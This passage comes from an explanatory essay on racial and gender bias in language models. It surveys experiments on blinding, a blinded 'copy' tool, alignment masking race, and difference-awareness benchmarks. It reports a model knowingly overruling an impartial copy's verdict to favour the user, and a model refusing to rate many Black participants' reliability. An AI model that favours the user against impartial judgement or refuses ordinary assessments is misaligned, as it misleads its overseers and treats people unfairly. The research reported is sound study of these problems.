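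Every instruction moved the answers further from those of a model that had not been given the information. Asking the model for the decision it would have made without the information, which was what the researchers wanted, moved them furthest. A redacted text did not solve the problem either if the original stayed in the conversation.

The same instructions partly reduced the systematic differences between groups. To see how both can be true, suppose a model's blinded score is 1, and it gives a Black applicant 2 and a white applicant 0. Each score is 1 logit from the blinded answer, and the two are 2 logits apart. If an instruction moves both scores to 6, the gap between the applicants disappears, but each is now 5 logits from the blinded answer. Something similar seems to have happened here, because asking the models to answer as if they didn't know the applicant's race or gender made a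 yes much more likely overall.

The two applicants now have the same score, which might satisfy a defender of equal treatment, but a bank that added the instruction would also approve loans that its model would otherwise have refused. The simple instructions also didn't make the groups equal. Both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women was, if anything, stronger when it was told to ignore gender. In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know. Only the redacted text in the same conversation removed any detectable difference between groups.

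The blinded versions also differ from the others in wording, for example in using "they", so some of the distance may come from models' general sensitivity to phrasing. The comparison would be easier to interpret if Christian and Mazor had measured how much the answers change when a prompt includes an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed. The models also had to answer in one word, so the results may not carry over to newer models that reason before answering.

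### Consulting a copy that never knew

People cannot go back and find out what they would have decided before learning an applicant's race and gender, but a model can do something close to that. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which has no access to the original conversation. The original model can remove race and gender from the application, send the rest to the copy and receive the copy's answer before replying.

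When the researchers gave both models a correctly redacted prompt and the copy's answer, the models usually adopted that answer. Their responses were then closer to the blinded ones than when the models had no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

On their own, the models used the tool much less well. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when told to answer as if it didn't know them. It never consulted one when told only not to discriminate. It never stated the person's race or gender in its redactions, but it left "he" or "she" in up to a third of them. Qwen left such pronouns in most of its redactions. Sometimes a model left out the question, even though the copy couldn't see the original conversation.

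A model can also overrule its copy. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and another person, and the copy did not know which one was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. The exchange leaves a record, though, so an employer can find the cases in which a model rejected the blinded answer.

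The method takes extra computing time, and it has the same weakness as deleting names by hand. If the redacted application still mentions Morehouse College, the copy may infer the applicant's race. Christian and Mazor also accept that some decisions are fairer when the decision-maker knows certain facts, which a blinded copy would lack.

An employer who always wants the blinded answer doesn't need the first model to make the decision, because he can redact the application and submit only that version. Consulting a copy is more useful when the information comes up in the middle of a conversation, or when the model needs it for another part of the task.

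### Lacking a fact and lacking a concept

The models' failure to simulate ignorance recalls another argument by Deigan, who held that Mary already had the concept of red in her black-and-white room. He argues that having a concept prevents a thinker from seeing things as people without it do. Children between about 6 and 12 often have a single concept that mixes weight and density. If two blocks balance on a scale but only one sinks in water, the children want to say that the sinking block is heavier, but they can see that it isn't. An adult can explain why they are puzzled but can't share their puzzlement, because she knows that one block could be denser.

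Deigan thinks that if the adult refrained from using her concept, she would come closer to the children's view but not fully share it. The chess grandmaster Judit Polgár could copy a weak player's moves, but only by seeing and rejecting better moves that the weak player never notices. Deigan admits that he has no decisive argument to offer those who disagree. He also says his conclusion that having a concept has a drawback depends on whether understanding other people from the inside is valuable.

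Christian and Mazor's experiment does not test whether a model with the concept of race can judge an applicant as if race did not exist. Deigan's argument might suggest that it cannot, but that argument is about people. Christian and Mazor's blinded copy has the same weights as the original model, so it has whatever concept of race the original has, but it is not given the applicant's race. Hindsight bias is a closer human parallel to the experiment, since it too concerns people who cannot set aside a fact.

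An employer can withhold a fact from a model by starting a new conversation, but the concept of race would still be in the model's weights. To withhold the concept, developers would have to train a model on text with all discussion of race removed, or erase the concept after training. Even then, the model could treat an applicant named Lakisha worse because of associations with her name.

Deigan's argument also sets a higher standard than fairness needs. He is concerned with sharing another person's way of thinking, whereas an applicant needs only the decision that the model would have made without knowing her race. A model could give her that decision even if it had the concept of race and knew hers, provided it could accurately predict its own blinded answers. GPT-4.1 and Qwen predicted theirs badly, but it does not follow that every model with the concept would. Christian and Mazor doubt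 that greater capability will help, because a more capable model would also have a more capable self to predict.

Blinding depends on someone grasping race and gender, because whoever redacts an application has to recognise which details reveal them. A model that did not grasp them could delete the words on a list, but it could not identify what the list had missed.

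## The case for letting models use race and gender to detect bias

Some researchers want models to use race and gender to detect bias. They argue that a model must recognise race to recognise racism, and that some questions have different right answers for different groups. Anyone who tries to blind a model to a category assumes that it lacks the category, can lose it or can ignore it, whereas difference awareness depends on a model that has the category and can identify when it matters.

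### Why recognising bias takes the categories

Someone who warns a company against lowering its standards "just to hire more women" is suggesting that female applicants are weaker, as Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. The same warning about men does less harm because there is no common stereotype of men as unqualified. A model that treated "women" and "men" as interchangeable could not tell that the warning about women is more harmful. An employer might also have a model check managers' comments on applicants. If a manager calls an applicant named Lakisha "surprisingly articulate", the model has to know something about how people have talked about Black Americans to see what is wrong with the remark.

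Measuring discrimination also requires racial and gender categories. Every name-swap test starts from a list of names sorted by race. An employer who deleted all information about race could not find out whether Black applicants with good records got fewer interviews.

US law also treats groups differently in some cases. The military draft has applied only to men. A shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it may have to make an exception for a hijab. A model that gives the same answer for everyone gets such questions wrong. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic's chatbot Claude told Wang and colleagues that the US military held men and women to the same fitness standards. In medicine, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson found in 2024 that taking race into account can help an algorithm correct for differences in data quality between groups.

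Using race to detect bias does not mean that Lakisha should get a different answer from Emily. An employer could hide race from the model that screens applicants and reveal it to a second model that reviews the results.

### How alignment can hide race from a model

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether alignment makes models worse at noticing race. Two team members, Bai and Hofmann, had led earlier studies of models that reject a stereotype when asked about it but then act on it.

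The team wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An implicit prompt gives the model two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and asks it to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. The matching explicit prompt asks the model how strongly it agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Other prompts use words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives. An unbiased model would never agree with the explicit statements, and it would answer the implicit prompts at random, pairing "black" with the negative word half the time.

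Sun and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same initial training data. The table gives the percentage of biased answers.

| Type of prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Implicit | 64.1 | 91.4 | 50 |

Alignment almost eliminated the bias in the model's statements about the groups but made its word associations considerably more biased. Sun and colleagues think the associations got worse because, unless the prompt makes clear that "black" and "white" are races, the aligned model treats them as colours and its safeguards against racist output do not activate.

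To test this, they turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B and used a relative of the interchange intervention. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt into a new prompt, which asked whether an unspecified word referred to race or colour. They then calculated

race-blind score = rise in P("color") − rise in P("race"),

where each rise is the change that the copied activations produce. A positive score means that they push the model towards "color". The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ordinary implicit prompts. It scored 0.189 when the prompt told it to consider black and white purely as colours, and the two results followed nearly the same pattern from layer to layer. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the score was −0.345, so the aligned model could represent race when the prompt made it plain. The base model scored −0.022 on the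 ordinary prompts, which suggests that it kept both readings open.

This is roughly what Pock, Ye and Moore would expect, since they think alignment narrows what a base model has learned. It also supports the idea that a model can have a concept of race but fail to use it because training taught it to avoid the subject.

### Whether a colour association is a racial bias

As in Bai and colleagues' word test, some of these pairings may reflect other uses of the colour words rather than race. When Sun and colleagues told the aligned 70B model to treat the words purely as colours, it still paired "black" with the bad word 93.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as without that instruction. In the version that used names, which was the most clearly about people, the model paired Black names with the bad words 38.5% of the time. It linked those words with white names more often, so it showed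 no bias against Black people in this version.

Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, even if the speaker meant no harm. This is a sensible way to judge the effect on readers, because a Black user who sees a chatbot write "black" next to "guilty" can't know that the model was processing a colour. But under this definition, the result shows that alignment made the model worse at recognising when its words could be about race, not that it made the model more prejudiced.

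The explanation also has a gap, because the contrast between explicit and implicit bias comes from the 70B model, while the evidence about activations comes from the 8B model. After alignment, the 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it lacks the effective safeguards that the explanation requires. Its race-blind score on those prompts was 0.005, so even there its activations leaned no further towards race than towards colour.

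All the models belonged to one family, and the effect depends entirely on one pair of words with two meanings. "Woman" and "man" have no such second meaning, so the result may not carry over to gender. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that alignment does not generally blind models to group differences. When they compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the tuned versions were better at recognising differences between groups.

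### Adding race to the activations

If the aligned model is biased because it fails to recognize race, restoring that recognition should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then substituted them for the activations of the same words in the implicit prompts. In the aligned 8B model, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association with weapons fell the most, from 90% to 57.5%. The substitution worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18.

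Next, Sun and colleagues trained the model further on 431 examples, each pairing an ambiguous sentence about "black" and "white" with a response that treated the words as races. This lowered implicit bias to 42.4%, or to 58.7% when they trained only the later layers. Neutral is 50%, so the two results were about equally close to it, on opposite sides, though Sun and colleagues consider the lower figure better.

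The training examples may also have taught the model more than what the words refer to. One response said that white and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A model trained on hundreds of such sentences might give fairer answers because it has learned to bring up discrimination. The substituted activations came from a phrase with no reference to discrimination, so they are a cleaner test of whether awareness of race helps. Their effect was smaller but still substantial.

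The extra training also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5% when only the early layers were trained, but the model sometimes made an encouraging remark about the groups instead of answering the question, even when the text contained the answer. The share of such responses rose from 0.7% to 3.7% with training in the early layers, and to 17.4% with training in the later ones. These responses would not help an employer who asks which of two applicants has a driving licence.

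Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring by neutralising a race direction, nearly the opposite of what Sun and colleagues did. Both methods can work because race seems to have affected the hiring models' decisions, whereas the model in the word task failed to take race into account.

### Ignoring race by ignoring the person

A model that avoids race can also end up disregarding what people of that race say. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue ones. A participant draws a chip from one of them and reports its colour. The model first rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1, then works out which urn the chip came from. A rating of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because a false report is then as likely as a true one. The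 reports were true 80% of the time, but the models weren't told this. The researchers varied only the short description of each participant, such as "a Black male professor".

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, gave a rating of exactly 0.5 to 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. In one such case it explained that it did not adjust reliability for race, gender or profession. When it did assess the participants, it trusted the Black ones slightly more, with an average rating of 0.85 against 0.81. If π is the share of reports that the model set aside and *d* its average rating for the rest, then

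average trust = *d* − π(*d* − 0.5).

This gives 0.85 − 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.69 for Black participants and 0.81 − 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.78 for white participants. Overall, the model gave less weight to what Black participants reported, although it rated them higher when it didn't refuse to give a rating. An audit without the refusals would have shown a small bias in favour of Black participants.

Telling the model to ignore the description made matters worse, as similar instructions did in Christian and Mazor's experiment. With this instruction and less reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna set aside 63% to 93% of every group's reports, including those from participants with no description. The explanations for refusals also depended on the word used for the group. In English, 65% of refusals for "Black" participants mentioned identity. In Spanish, 70% of refusals for "afrodescendiente" did, but none of those for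 "negro", which can refer to the same people. A model with a firm grasp of the category should have recognised it under both names.

Other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did so more often for white participants. The experiment is evidence against mentioning someone's race and relying on the model to disregard it, but not against hiding race. When the prompt included no description of participants and no instruction about race, the model set aside only 13% of their reports.

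Evidence about the individual was the most effective remedy. Arnold and colleagues had five versions of the models play twelve rounds. They scored the models' ratings for accuracy and told the models after each round whether the report had been true. In four of the five versions, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

### Measuring difference awareness

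Most tests of fairness cannot detect a failure to notice relevant differences, because they count any difference in treatment as bias. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and reported that 32 of them reward a model for treating groups identically. (Their table in fact lists 32 of 40 components, which come from 30 of the 37 benchmarks.)

They then wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the groups differ in a way that matters, and in the other half they don't. Four benchmarks are descriptive: the answers depend on facts or law. These cover religion in different countries, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law and claims for asylum. The other four are normative: the answers depend on values. These cover which of two assumptions or phrases does more harm, which groups should get help entering an occupation, and who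 may take part in certain cultural practices.

Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike. Suppose a model gives these answers on one benchmark:

| Questions | Picks the correct group (top row) or the first group (bottom row) | Picks the other group | Treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ | *A* = 600 | *B* = 100 | *C* = 300 |
| Groups do not differ | *D* = 150 | *E* = 50 | *F* = 800 |

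Difference awareness is the share of real differences that the model gets right:

*A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*) = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60.

Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only where it should:

*A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*) = 600 / 800 = 0.75.

A model that guesses at random scores one third on both measures. A model that always picks a group can do well on the first but will score poorly on the second. Neither measure distinguishes a model that overlooks a difference from one that gets it backwards. If *B* were 400 and *C* were 0, both scores would stay the same, although the model would choose the wrong group in 40% of the questions where the choice matters. Wang and colleagues suggest (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*) as an additional measure, which would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 with this change.

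They tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on two established fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. More knowledge apparently made models better at identifying when to distinguish between groups, but no more likely to do it.

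More recent models do well on some of these questions. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave samples of the questions to thirteen models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.75 and 0.79 for difference awareness and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 0.81 and 0.86. On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 scored no higher than about 0.40 for difference awareness but at least 0.96 for contextual awareness. It seldom picked a group, but when it did, it was nearly always right that the groups differed.

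The scores are ranges because Tang and colleagues asked each question in 22 formats, which varied, for example, in whether the options had letters or bullet points. For a typical model and topic, the format explained about 90% of the variation in difference awareness across repeated runs. Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.83 on the questions about helping groups into occupations. A score from one format is therefore weak evidence of whether a model grasps the difference between two groups.

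### Asking a model to correct itself

A model that recognises stereotypes might be able to find them in its own answers. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli et al., 2023) proposed a method called moral self-correction, which adds an instruction such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to a question. Larger models benefited more from it. In 2024, Gallegos and colleagues proposed self-debiasing, which aims to have a model recognise and reduce its own stereotypes without further training. In one version, the model answers a question and is then told to remove the bias and answer again.

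These methods are inexpensive and don't require anyone to define an unbiased answer. Their weakness is that they therefore rely on the model's own definition. Bai and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could rarely spot the bias in its own answers.

Wang and colleagues tried four instructions of this kind on three of the larger 2024 models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to answering that neither sex was. The main exception was asylum, where Wang and colleagues suspect that a model instructed to be less biased tends to accept one group's claim rather than reject both.

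Part of this result comes from models following instructions. One of the four instructions said that the law forbade the model to consider any protected characteristic, so a model given that instruction should decline to distinguish men from women. But a request to avoid stereotypes doesn't justify denying a true statement about who works in an occupation. Models seem to deny such statements because they treat "unbiased" as meaning "the same for everyone".

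### Knowing when a difference matters

Wang and colleagues tried to remedy this with three prompts that asked models for more awareness of group differences. One prompt said that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. Difference awareness rose on the normative questions, but contextual awareness generally fell. The models distinguished between groups more often, including where they shouldn't have.

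In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models can recognise relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had models first decide whether group membership matters to a question, then answer it. Their prompt uses two principles from John Rawls to explain the choice, one about equal liberty and one that permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Defenders of blinding also cite Rawls, for his veil of ignorance.

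Across ten models and the four normative benchmarks, the two-step prompt gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 cases. GPT-5.6 Luna's results on the occupation questions show how the prompt did this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report, so its figures are approximate.

| Prompt | Where groups differ | Where groups do not differ |
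|---|---|---|
| Question only | 76.8 | 44 |
| Self-debiasing (average of three versions) | 24.8 | 91 |
| Two steps | 89.7 | 14 |
| Two steps, with the correct first step supplied | 91.6 | 80 |

Self-debiasing made the model treat groups alike on almost every question, while the two-step prompt led it to favour one group on nearly all of them. In the first step, the model classified group membership as relevant to 97% of the questions, when the correct figure was 50%. The model was less accurate overall with the two-step prompt than when it answered the questions directly.

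The last row is more encouraging. When the researchers told the model whether the difference mattered, it usually answered correctly in both kinds of case, so its main difficulty on these questions was deciding whether race or gender was relevant. On the questions about harmful assumptions, by contrast, most models did about equally well whether the researchers supplied the right label or the wrong one, so judging relevance correctly would not have helped them much.

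Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two principles inside seven open models. They found the units whose activations changed most when they switched the label from the first step, then turned off 100 per layer. The share of correct answers fell by 14 percentage points where groups differed and by 20 where they did not, while turning off random units made almost no difference. Without any label, six of the seven models leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70% of the questions, which fits the idea of an easy default. But the researchers identified the units by changing a single word in the prompt, "liberty" or "difference", so some of them may respond to that word rather than to a principle of fairness.

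### Stereotypes and disputed answers

A model that is more likely to distinguish between groups may also be more likely to stereotype them. *DART* (2026) describes a training method that raised a small Llama model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. It also reports "harm drift", in which the model's explanations became more harmful as its answers became more accurate. Further training on corrected explanations helped, though the results were still mixed. Some of the apparent harm may come from the measurements, which relied on toxicity detectors and other models' judgments, neither of which was designed for text that has to mention social groups.

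The normative questions raise a different problem, because people disagree about the answers. One is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white Americans working as management analysts. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, on the ground that past discrimination needs correcting. Someone who believes employers should never consider race would choose neither group and score zero on every such question, even if they understood race well. On these questions, difference awareness therefore partly measures agreement with a policy.

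Wang and colleagues state the value behind each normative benchmark, invite users to choose the ones they accept, and advise against averaging the scores. They also argue, fairly, that leaving such values unstated, as most fairness tests do, doesn't make a test neutral. But because the normative questions depend on values, a low score on them can't by itself show that a model fails to recognise differences. A low score on the descriptive questions is better evidence of that.

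Even if one accepts the policy, a high score may not show that a model considered whether anyone had discriminated. The occupation always pays well above the median wage in the questions where help is warranted, and well below it in the others, so a model could score well by favouring the minority group whenever a job is well paid.

It is hard to judge when a racial or gender difference matters, but this is a stronger reason to keep race and gender out of hiring decisions than out of checks on those decisions. If a screening model wrongly treats Lakisha's race as relevant, she may lose an interview, or someone else may lose one to her. If a reviewing model wrongly flags her rejection as discriminatory, a person can read the file and dismiss the warning. That works only if someone reads the file and the model doesn't raise so many false alarms that people stop looking.
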